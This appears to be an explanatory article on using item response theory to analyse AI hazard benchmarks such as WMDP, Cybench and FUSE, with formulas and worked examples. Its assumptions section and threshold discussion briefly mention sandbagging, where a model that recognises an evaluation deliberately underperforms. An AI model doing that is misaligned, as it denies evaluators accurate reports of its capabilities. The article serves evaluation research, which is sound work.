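# Item response theory and item difficulty analysis for AI hazard benchmarks

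## Hazard benchmarks and the basic tools of item analysis

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to estimate whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, chiefly in biology, chemistry or cyber offence. AI developers and government institutions run these benchmarks, which usually produce one percentage per model. Item analysis is the study of the individual questions or tasks, called items, behind that percentage. It examines how hard each item is, how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, and whether it is flawed. Its methods come from educational and psychological testing, and the most developed is item response theory, a family of formulas for the probability that a given test-taker succeeds on a given item.

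The percentages matter because people use them to make decisions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company decided to release Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code, with open weights. Meta ran CWM and three existing open-weight models through the same hazard tests, and released CWM after concluding that its abilities were comparable to or below theirs. The tests used two very different formats.

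### Multiple choice and completed tasks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public multiple-choice test of dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop.

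The writers began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how someone might carry out an attack. In biology, the steps go from the idea, through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, to release. In cybersecurity, the steps are reconnaissance, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, and keeping control of the compromised machine. The writers then looked for questions that an attacker would face along the way.

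Publishing truly dangerous questions with their answers would help an attacker, so the test uses "proxy" questions. These cover knowledge that is a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further experts screened each biology and chemistry question, again for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped review the set against US export controls.

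Li and colleagues kept 122 of the biology questions they had removed as a private set. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the public and private questions before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge from it. Both times, its accuracy was similar on the two sets. This is some evidence that accuracy on the public questions reflects accuracy on the more dangerous ones, but it is limited because it comes from one small model.

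According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help, because it may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

Agentic tasks test whether a model can carry out a job. The model issues commands, sees the results and issues more until it finishes or runs out of time. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 challenges from "capture the flag" hacking competitions, in which the player has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. An attempt succeeds only if the model produces the string. Meta gave each model a command line and a Python interpreter, allowed ten attempts of 15 minutes per challenge, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Counting any success can raise scores considerably, since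 a model with a 10% chance on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

The formats differ in two ways that matter for the statistics discussed later. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right on a four-choice question and almost no chance of matching a hidden string. It is also less clear what counts as the test-taker in an agentic task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, treats the test-taker as the model together with its scaffold, the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

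### What an average leaves out

In Meta's tests, CWM and Qwen3-Coder, one of the comparison models, each solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges (25%). The solve rates by difficulty imply that Qwen3-Coder solved eight easy challenges, one medium and one hard, while CWM solved seven easy, two medium and one hard, so they can't have solved the same ten. gpt-oss-120b had the highest total, 11, but solved none of the eight hard challenges, while Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 7, and solved one of them. This difference matters to anyone worried about difficult attacks. Even the breakdown by difficulty doesn't show whether the three models that solved a hard challenge all solved the same one.

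A WMDP average has the same problem on a larger scale. More than half of the questions concern cybersecurity and only one in nine concerns chemistry, so the average is mostly a cyber score. Of the 1,987 cyber questions, 1,242 deal with finding vulnerabilities and building exploits and only 20 with reconnaissance, so a model that got every reconnaissance question wrong would lose about one percentage point on the cyber part.

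### A small response matrix

To see the results on individual items behind an average score, an evaluator needs the response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, holding 1 for success and 0 for failure. Published benchmarks often don't include one. The collection that Stanford AIMS Lab maintains has the responses of eight models for Cybench but only the questions for WMDP, so anyone analysing WMDP's items has to find or produce the responses.

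Here is an invented matrix with five models and six items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass rate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
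| Item-total correlation | none | none | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.91 | |

The bottom two rows show the classical statistics. The pass rate is the share of models that succeed on the item. The item-total correlation is the ordinary correlation between an item's column and the models' totals on the other five items. Some analysts include the item in the total, which inflates the correlation when the test is short. A good item has a clearly positive correlation, because models that do well on the other items tend to pass it.

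Every model passes item 1 and every model fails item 2. Neither item has an item-total correlation, because all the models score the same on it, and neither helps rank these five models. In a hazard benchmark, though, item 2 is more worth keeping, because stronger models will presumably still pass item 1, while a first success on item 2 would be new information. Meta's report describes a real case of items that every model fails. Meta staff had the four models try to break into ten practice machines from the Hack The Box platform, and helped whenever a model got stuck. No model fully compromised any machine, so pass/fail scoring gives every model a zero on all ten and hides the differences in their progress, which averaged between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps.

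Item 6 is strange because the two models that pass it got only 2 and 1 of the other items right, while the three that fail it got 4, 4 and 3. The correlation between the item's scores and the totals on the other items is −0.91. To compute it, we multiply each model's deviation from the item's mean by its deviation from the mean of the other totals and add the products, which gives −2.6. We then divide by 2.86, the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations (1.2 and 6.8).

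The most likely explanation for such a number is a wrong answer key. Suppose an expert checks item 6 and finds that models A, B and C all chose the correct option. Correcting the key raises C's score from 3 to 4 and lowers D's from 3 to 2, so two models that were tied are now two items apart out of six. Item 4's value also rises, from 0.17 to 0.91, because it had been low only due to the error in item 6, which distorted the total scores used to evaluate item 4. A and B remain tied whatever the expert does, because they pass and fail the same items.

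Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes how Truong and colleagues (2025) searched nine benchmarks for items with low or negative correlations. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and a grader that rejected "$7.00" when the key was "7". The chapter recommends inspecting flagged items before deleting them, since an item can also have a low correlation because it tests a different skill from the rest.

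On hazard benchmarks, refusals can also produce the pattern seen in item 6, if the strongest models have the most safety training and decline to answer the most dangerous questions. Somebody has to read the answers, because you can't tell a refusal from a wrong key from the correlation alone.

### Item response theory

A basic weakness of pass rates is that they depend on who took the test. If three weak models are added to the matrix, the pass rates of items 3, 4 and 5 will probably fall, even though the questions haven't changed. Item response theory tries to separate the effect of the test-takers from that of the items by giving each test-taker one number for ability and each item its own numbers for its properties.

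Item response theory was first developed for tests taken by people. Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, published its simplest version in 1960. Frederic Lord, an American psychometrician, did much to develop the wider family of models, and recent work on language models, such as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), still cites his 1980 book. Researchers still disagree, as they did then, about what to do when items don't fit the model. Followers of Rasch treat his formula as a standard and discard items that don't meet it. Others treat the formulas as descriptions and add parameters until they fit the data, because they think discarding poorly fitting items wastes information.

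Rasch's formula is the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

$P$ is the probability of success, $\theta$ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. A model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model one unit below it has a 27% chance. The unit is called the logit because $\theta - b$ is the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

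The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, $a$, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises near the item's difficulty:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing parameter, $c$, the chance of success that remains for a test-taker of very low ability:

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

For a four-choice question, $c$ should be near 0.25. A tempting wrong option can lower weak models' accuracy below chance, and an absurd option that they can rule out will raise it above chance.

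An item characteristic curve is the S-shaped plot of $P$ against $\theta$ for one item. Difficulty shifts the curve left or right, discrimination makes it steeper or flatter, and guessing raises its lower end. The table gives points on the curves of three items, all with difficulty 0.

| Ability (θ) | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 2, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
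| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The steep item is far better than the others at separating a model at −1 from a model at 1, but it is nearly useless for separating two models above 3. The next section covers item information, which measures how well an item distinguishes between models near each level of ability.

Which formula to use is partly an empirical question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted these IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks test refusal and truthfulness rather than dangerous capability, so the study provides evidence about the method but little about hazards. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight. A guessing parameter improved the fit on only one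 benchmark, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. That last result should not be extended to WMDP, because the language models in this study wrote free-text replies and had no one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

### Estimating abilities and items together

Suppose the item parameters are known, and a model passes items of difficulty −1 and 0 but fails an item of difficulty 2. Under the 1PL, the value of $\theta$ that maximizes the product of the probabilities of these three outcomes is about 1.24. At that ability, the model's chances of passing the three items are 0.90, 0.78 and 0.32, which add up to 2, the number of items it passed.

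A model that failed the easiest item and passed the two harder ones would also get 1.24, because under the 1PL the ability estimate depends only on how many items a model passes, not which ones. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that a leaderboard's average score is a complete summary of ability only if the 1PL fits the data. Under the 2PL, a success on an item with discrimination 2 counts twice as much as one on an item with discrimination 1, so two models with equal averages can have different abilities.

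Evaluators don't know the item parameters beforehand, so they have to estimate them and the abilities from the same table of ones and zeros. Choosing the best values for everything at once tends to exaggerate discriminations, and adding more test-takers does not correct the error. The common remedy is marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that the abilities in the panel (the models whose answers go into the fit) follow a bell curve. The program starts from rough guesses about the items and calculates how probable each level of ability is for each model, given that model's answers. It then refits every item's curve to those weighted abilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. NCME's *Foundations of IRT Estimation Overview* (2025), a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, separates this calibration of the items from the later scoring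 of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also estimate the item parameters first, then assign each model the most probable ability given its answers.

The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so analysts by convention set the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the panel's average. No point on the scale marks where danger begins, so anyone who wants such a threshold needs other information to set it.

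The procedure would fail on the invented matrix. The estimated difficulty of item 1, which every model passes, would fall without limit, and that of item 2, which every model fails, would rise without limit. Item 5 cleanly separates the two strongest models from the other three. A steeper curve always fits such a split better, so the item's estimated discrimination would also grow without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deleted the items on which all their models agreed. Even with 192 models, they also needed mild prior assumptions to constrain the remaining parameters. Tests for people tend to have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks often have many more items than models.

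### The assumptions

These methods rest on assumptions that psychometricians made with people in mind. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, warn against applying them to AI without examining them first. For example, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire, a change that people would hardly notice, can substantially alter a language model's answers. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because they can answer the same question repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, an evaluator can therefore ask a model a question twenty times and measure its probability of success directly. This lets evaluators check some assumptions that had to be taken on trust when testing people.

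There are five to keep in view.

1. One dominant ability accounts for success across the items. A model that knows virology well and cannot read assembly code would break this on a test that mixes the two.
2. Given a model's ability, its answers to different items are independent. Questions that share a passage or a prompt template can violate this, because a model that misreads the shared part will tend to miss all of them.
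3. The chance of success rises with ability on every item. A wrong answer key breaks this, and so does a refusal that only strong models make.
4. An item's parameters are the same for every test-taker. If one model met the question in its training data, the item is easier for that model than for others of the same ability. Agentic tasks raise a further doubt, because the agent's early moves can change how hard the rest of the task is.
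5. Test-takers give their best effort. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are concerned with sandbagging, in which a model that recognises an evaluation deliberately changes its behaviour. Milder failures also count: Meta's staff saw gpt-oss-120b respond to some Cybench challenges with general advice on how to solve them instead of solving them, and thought that this might have contributed to its zero on the hard ones.

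## What the theory predicts about which items separate strong models

How useful an item is depends on the ability of the model taking it. Item response theory measures this with item information, which is how much an item reduces uncertainty about ability at a given ability level. Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Information Function*, trace the term to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who defined information as one divided by the variance of an estimate. The higher the information at a model's ability level, the less its ability estimates would vary across repeated tests.

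### Item information

An item's information at ability $\theta$ is the squared slope of its characteristic curve at that point, divided by $P(1-P)$, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The slope is how much the chance of success changes when ability changes, and the variance is how much luck there is in one result. Under the 2PL the slope equals $aP(1-P)$, so the formula reduces to

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

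The term $P(1-P)$ peaks at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing, and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes predictable. An item that a model is almost certain to pass therefore provides almost no information about that model's ability. Discrimination is squared in the formula, so doubling it quadruples the information where the model's ability equals the item's difficulty.

A frontier model with an ability of 3 is three standard deviations above the panel average. For this model, an item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 3 has an information of 0.56. An item with the same discrimination but difficulty 0 has only 0.02, because the model passes it 99% of the time. An item with difficulty 3 but discrimination 0.5 has 0.06. So the items that best separate strong models should be those that the models pass about half the time and that have high discrimination.

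Steep items also go out of date faster. The table shows how information falls as a model's ability moves above or below the item's difficulty.

| Distance from difficulty (logits) | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

At the right difficulty, the steepest item gives four times as much information as a middling one. Two logits away, it gives only about a fifth as much as one middling item. If an evaluator keeps only the steepest items for today's frontier models, the test will therefore work very well at first but stop working quite suddenly as models improve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly warn that their own shortened tests reproduce the full benchmark's scores, but that the same items are not guaranteed to stay informative for future models.

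### Test information and the standard error of ability

The information of a whole test is the sum of the information of its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate follows from it:

$$I_{\text{test}}(\theta) = \sum_j I_j(\theta), \qquad SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I_{\text{test}}(\theta)}}$$

Roughly 68% of the estimates fall within one standard error of the true ability. For the model with ability 3, twenty items with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 3 provide total information of 11.25, which gives a standard error of 0.30. Twenty items with the same discrimination but difficulty 0 provide only 0.49, which gives a standard error of about 1.4. Matching the precision of the twenty hard items would take 460 of the easy ones.

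Even the figure of 1.4 makes the easy test look better than it is. A model with an ability of 3 has an 80% chance of passing all twenty easy items, and a perfect score gives no best estimate of ability, because a higher ability always fits slightly better. The evaluator gets only a lower bound. A model with an ability below about 1.2 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the true ability is probably above that. This bound is useful for some purposes, but it can't rank two models that both passed every item.

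Ranking strong models takes many items, even when the items are well chosen. If two models' estimated abilities are half a logit apart and each estimate has a standard error of 0.30, the standard error of the difference is 0.42, so the gap could easily be noise. To distinguish a true gap of half a logit from noise at the 95% level, an evaluator would need about 57 items with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty midway between the two models' abilities.

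These sums assume that the answers are independent once ability is fixed. Suppose the residuals for pairs of items have an average correlation of 0.05, perhaps because many of the tasks use the same tool. The information from $n$ equally informative items is then $n$ times the information from one, divided by $1 + 0.05(n-1)$. Twenty well-matched items would give a standard error of 0.42 instead of 0.30, and adding more items of the same kind could never reduce it below 0.30. New items on a different part of the subject would help more than extra items on the same part.

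*The Basics of Item Response Theory*, an introductory textbook, points out that none of these formulas depend on which test-takers sit the test. Once the item parameters are known, an evaluator can calculate the standard error for any ability level in advance, including one that no model has reached yet. But the items that would be informative at that level are the ones every current model fails, and nobody can estimate their difficulty from those models' answers.

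Some hazard evaluations have begun to publish standard errors. In *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use four-choice questions to estimate the chemical and biological knowledge of twelve commercial models, and report each model's ability in logits with a standard error. They call the result an interval measurement, meaning that equal gaps on the scale represent equal differences in ability. Stanford AIMS Lab thinks this interpretation holds only for data that fit Rasch's 1PL. Under the 2PL, how much a given gap in ability changes the log-odds of a correct answer depends on the item, so the scale's even spacing comes from the choice of formula. The order of the models holds whether or not the scale is interval, but claims like "the lead has halved" are less well supported under the 2PL.

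### What guessing does to information

On a multiple-choice test, some successes are luck, which makes every success less informative. With a guessing parameter, the formula becomes

$$I(\theta) = a^2 \, \frac{1-P}{P} \left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

This simplifies to the 2PL information for the same discrimination and difficulty, multiplied by $(P-c)/P$, the share of the model's chance of success that lies above the guessing floor. Most of that chance lies above the floor for an easy item, but almost none of it does for an item far beyond the model's ability.

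Here are three items with discrimination 1.5, again for a model at 3.

| Difficulty | Chance of success when c = 0.25 | Information when c = 0 | Information when c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (three logits too easy) | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| 3 (matched) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 6 (three logits too hard) | 0.26 | 0.024 | 0.0008 |

If models can't guess the answer, an item that is too hard for a model is exactly as informative as one that is too easy by the same distance. With a one-in-four chance of guessing right, the easy item loses 25% of its information and the hard item loses 97%. An item whose difficulty matches the model's ability loses 40%, so an evaluator needs 34 such items instead of 20 to reach a standard error of 0.30. Guessing also shifts the ability at which an item is most informative to about 0.2 logits above the item's difficulty.

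Comparing the model at 3 with a weaker model at 2 shows why the two ends differ so much. On the item that is too hard, their chances of success are 25.8% and 25.2%. Both succeed mostly by luck, so a success is hardly any evidence for the stronger model. On the item that is too easy, their chances of failure are 0.8% and 3.6%. Failures are rare, but the weaker model is more than four times as likely to fail. The difference arises because the formula allows for lucky guesses on hard items but not for accidental failures on easy ones.

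A multiple-choice test is much less informative when models score near chance than when they get nearly everything right. Adding extremely difficult four-option questions to a saturated test like WMDP would therefore do little to separate strong models. It would take about 8,700 questions that are three logits too hard, more than twice the number in WMDP, to provide as much information as twenty at the right level. Agentic tasks that require retrieving a hidden string don't have this problem because models can't pass by guessing. On a task of difficulty 6, a model with ability 3 is more than four times as likely to pass as a model with ability 2, so even one success, though unlikely, would be real evidence of higher ability.

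The advantage of the ceiling may be smaller than this suggests, because strong models sometimes fail easy items for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a refusal, a badly formatted answer or an error in the key. Psychometricians can account for such slips with a fourth parameter that caps the chance of success below 1. With a cap of 95%, the information of the item that is three logits too easy falls from 0.018 to about 0.002. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a four-parameter model on their eight refusal and truthfulness benchmarks, and it didn't improve the fit on any of them. This is only mildly reassuring for hazard benchmarks, which count a refusal as a failure, because their scoring counts it as a success on most of the eight.

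### Ranking models and deciding about a threshold

A benchmark meant to tell strong models apart needs high information at those models' ability levels. Safety decisions often depend instead on whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability level above which a company or government institute would restrict access. A benchmark used for such a decision needs high information at the threshold, regardless of the newest models' abilities.

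*The Basics of Item Response Theory* makes the same distinction for tests of people. A general reading test should measure well over a wide range of ability. A scholarship test only has to separate candidates just above the cutoff from those just below it, so its information should peak at the cutoff, and it doesn't matter if it measures the very best candidates badly.

In an invented example, a cyber benchmark has 60 agentic tasks, all with discrimination 1.5 and no chance of success by guessing. Twenty are introductory (difficulty −2), twenty intermediate (difficulty 1) and twenty advanced (difficulty 3). The evaluator has set the danger threshold at an ability of 1, based on other evidence, such as a trial in which novices used models to attempt attacks. The three newest frontier models all have abilities near 3.

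| Tasks | Information at the threshold (θ = 1) | Standard error | Information at the frontier (θ = 3) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 introductory | 0.49 | 1.43 | 0.02 | 6.3 |
| 20 intermediate | 11.25 | 0.30 | 2.03 | 0.70 |
| 20 advanced | 2.03 | 0.70 | 11.25 | 0.30 |

Each of the newest models passes an intermediate task 95% of the time, so all three will pass about 17 of the twenty. By the usual rule, those 17 are saturated. If the evaluator deletes every saturated task, the benchmark loses those 17, all the introductory tasks, and two or three advanced tasks that all three models passed by luck. The standard error then rises only slightly at the frontier, from 0.27 to about 0.31, but doubles at the threshold, from 0.27 to about 0.54. Deleting the tasks is reasonable if the benchmark is used only to rank frontier models, but it removes most of what is useful for the decision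 about the threshold.

The loss matters when someone tests a model below the frontier. Suppose a laboratory wants to release the weights of a smaller model, and the model fails all twenty advanced tasks. That is weak evidence of safety, because a model exactly at the threshold would also fail all twenty 38% of the time. The intermediate tasks are much more informative here. If the model passes five of the twenty intermediate tasks, its estimated ability is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.34, about two standard errors below the threshold. If it passes sixteen, the estimate is 1.92, well above the threshold. The same tasks would also help test whether a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge from a strong model has lowered its ability far enough.

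A model exactly at the threshold would pass 19 or more of the intermediate tasks about twice in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator can therefore be confident that a frontier model with 19 passes is above the threshold, even though these tasks estimate its ability with a standard error of 0.70.

The introductory tasks are not useful for measuring models at the threshold or the frontier, because models at both levels almost always pass them. With twenty of these tasks, the standard error at the threshold is 1.43. Their only remaining use might be to catch a strong model that fails them on purpose.

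An item can also become useless because the threshold changes, even if the item and the models stay the same. Suppose the evaluator moves the ability threshold for concern to 5, perhaps because defences have improved. Each intermediate task then has an information of less than 0.01 at the threshold, and all twenty together give a standard error of 3. The tasks are then saturated for ranking and also useless for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Being saturated or below the frontier therefore isn't enough to justify dropping an item, and the evaluator also has to state the threshold.

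### Gathering evidence about a threshold

*A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) covers tests that stop as soon as they can place a candidate on one side of a cutoff. Thompson distinguishes two ways of choosing items and pairs each with a different decision rule. Items chosen for their information at the candidate's estimated ability go with a confidence interval, and testing continues until the whole interval lies on one side of the cutoff. Items chosen for their information at the cutoff go with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947.

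Wald's rule compares two hypotheses about the model's ability, for instance that it is 0.7 (just below the threshold of 1) or 1.3 (just above). After each task, the evaluator multiplies a running ratio by the probability of the result under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. Testing stops when the ratio rises above $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ or falls below $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of calling a safe model dangerous and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of calling a dangerous model safe.

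Each pass on an intermediate task multiplies the ratio by 1.57, and each failure divides it by 1.57. If both error rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19, and the ratio passes one of them once the model's passes and failures differ by seven. An introductory task adds almost no evidence under this rule, since a pass multiplies the ratio by only 1.01, and the evaluator would need almost 300 passes in a row to reach the upper limit.

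The two error rates don't have to be equal. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm could set $\beta$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 10%. The model would then count as safe once it had ten more failures than passes, and as dangerous once it had six more passes than failures.

Models close to the threshold need the most tasks. With both error rates at 5%, a model at exactly 1 would need 49 intermediate tasks on average, while a model at 2 would need about 11. A benchmark with only 20 tasks near the threshold will often have too few to decide a close case, and close cases are the hardest to decide on other grounds.

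Researchers have disagreed about which index of information to use. *Item selection in adaptive testing with the sequential probability ratio test* (1998) notes that choosing items by Fisher information keeps the standard error small, which is a goal of estimation, and proposes Kullback-Leibler information for deciding between hypotheses. According to Thompson, the choice of index makes little difference as long as both indices target the same point. Whether the items target the cutoff or the test-taker's ability matters much more.

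Guessing can also distort thresholds. Thompson describes a 1983 simulation by Mark Reckase that generated answers with a 3PL but ran the test with a 1PL. This mismatch effectively lowered the cutoff by 1.5 units of ability. On a hazard benchmark, a similar error would flag many models well below the real threshold. Later simulations found that using a 2PL in place of a 3PL caused much less error. All of these simulations modeled tests for people, so the size of the shift may differ for language models, but applying a 1PL to four-choice questions is still likely to produce false alarms.

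The threshold also has to mark the same level of ability after each recalibration. Analysts usually set the panel's average ability to zero, so if they add stronger models and recalibrate, every existing model's ability estimate moves down. If the panel's average has risen by 0.8 and the spread of abilities is unchanged, a threshold that was at 1 should become 0.2. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* shows a similar problem with 16 simulated test-takers who took an easy, a medium and a hard test. Each calibration set the average difficulty of its own test to zero, so the same group had average abilities of 0.44, 0.06 and −0.11. The textbook corrects this by subtracting the differences, which it can do because the same group took all three tests. For a hazard benchmark, evaluators would need to run some old models on the new items or keep some old items in the new test, which is harder if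 they delete everything below the frontier.

### Negative and near-zero discrimination

The information formula squares the discrimination, so an item with a discrimination of −1.5 has the same information as an item with 1.5. A program that picks the most informative items without checking the sign would select the negative item, which would then count against the strongest models.

As with item 6 in the invented matrix, the most likely cause of a negative slope is a wrong answer key. On a four-choice question, weak models guess, and about a quarter of them pick the option that the key wrongly marks as correct. Strong models pick the correct option, and the key marks them wrong. The success rate therefore falls from 25% towards zero as ability increases, when with the right key it would rise towards 100%. Deleting the item would discard a question that only strong models can answer, and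 ranking those models requires such questions. The evaluator can instead correct the key and rescore the stored answers without running any model again. If nobody notices the error, the benchmark understates what the strongest models can do, which is more dangerous in a hazard test than overstating it.

Near-zero values need the same check, partly because the fitting software can hide negative ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stabilize their estimates with a log-normal prior on discrimination, which rules out negative values. Under such a prior, a miskeyed item should get a discrimination close to zero and look merely uninformative. The plain item-total correlation can still be negative. Stanford AIMS Lab simulated a benchmark with eight bad items, four with flipped keys and four with random answers, and ranking the items by that correlation put all eight at the bottom. The simulation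 followed the 1PL exactly, so real data will be messier.

A near-zero value can also mean that the question is sound but too hard for the whole panel, so every model is guessing. Such an item is worth keeping. The wrong answers help distinguish it from a miskeyed item. If ten models guess independently on a four-choice question, the chance that they all pick the same wrong option is about three in a million. When they all do, the key may be wrong, the option may be a very tempting mistake, or the models may be closely related and share a mistake.

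## Item calibrations of biology and chemistry tests

Two studies from 2026 applied item response theory to hazard-related biology and chemistry tests. Researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, used it to identify which tasks still give evaluators information. Jin and colleagues used it in FUSE to place twelve commercial models on a scale of hazardous knowledge. The published details are sufficient to check the arithmetic, and the errors are mainly in the items that only the strongest models pass.

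### RAND's analysis of biology benchmarks

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, asked what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a set of harder tasks still discriminates between models. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks.

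RAND's summary of the report gives no figures for any of this, including the share of tasks that were uninformative. It also doesn't name the benchmarks, the models, the formula that the team fitted or the categories of the taxonomy. Even the share would be hard to interpret without knowing which models were tested. A task that every 2026 model passes is uninformative in a panel of 2026 models, but it may separate models well in a panel that goes back to 2023.

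Gains are concentrated in difficult tasks partly because older models have little room to improve on easy ones. Suppose a new generation of models raises ability from 2 to 3. Under the 1PL, the chance of passing a task of difficulty 0 rises from 88% to 95%, while the chance of passing a task of difficulty 2.5 rises from 38% to 62%, a gain more than three times as large. Any set of tasks would show this pattern if models were improving, including a set with no connection to weapons.

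It would be more interesting if models had improved faster on risk-relevant tasks than on other tasks of equal difficulty, because that would suggest they are gaining something specific to hazards rather than getting better at biology in general. It is unclear from the summary whether the team made this comparison. The summary also describes the difficult tasks as "theorized" to be relevant to real-world risks, so the link to risk comes from the researchers' reasoning, and the item statistics can't confirm it.

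### How FUSE calculates difficulty

FUSE's knowledge test has 3,773 four-choice questions, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry. Jin and colleagues took them from two collections of science questions, SciKnowEval and GPQA, and from a Chinese college-entrance examination. The twelve models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, come from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, and each answered every question.

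FUSE models the chance of success with a 1PL that has a guessing floor, so every item has a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25. The team's reason for fixing the discriminations is sound, since twelve models are too few to estimate 3,773 separate slopes. But it means that FUSE can't show which items discriminate well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination on their safety benchmarks. If hazard questions vary by a similar amount, FUSE gives items that discriminate well the same weight as equally difficult items that discriminate poorly.

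Difficulty comes directly from $p$, the share of the twelve models that answer the item correctly:

$$b = \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p-0.25}\right)$$

An item with a pass rate of 0.90 has a difficulty of $\ln(0.10/0.65)$, or −1.87, and one with a pass rate of 0.50 has a difficulty of $\ln(0.50/0.25)$, or 0.69. A difficulty of 0 corresponds to a pass rate of 0.625, halfway between the guessing rate of 0.25 and 1.

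The formula is undefined when every model passes an item, because it takes the logarithm of zero, and when a quarter or fewer pass, because the denominator is zero or negative. Jin and colleagues therefore replace pass rates above 0.999 with 0.999 and pass rates of 0.25 or below with 0.251. With one answer per item from each of twelve models, only ten difficulty values are possible.

| Models that pass, out of 12 | Pass rate | Difficulty (b) |
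|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00, replaced by 0.999 | −6.62 |
| 11 | 0.92 | −2.08 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −1.25 |
| 9 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 8 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.25 or less, replaced by 0.251 | 6.62 |

When the number of passing models falls from four to three, the difficulty jumps from 2.1 to 6.6. The size of the jump is arbitrary because it depends on the value the team substituted for low pass rates. Substituting 0.26 would have made the bottom row 4.30, and substituting 0.2501 would have made it 8.92.

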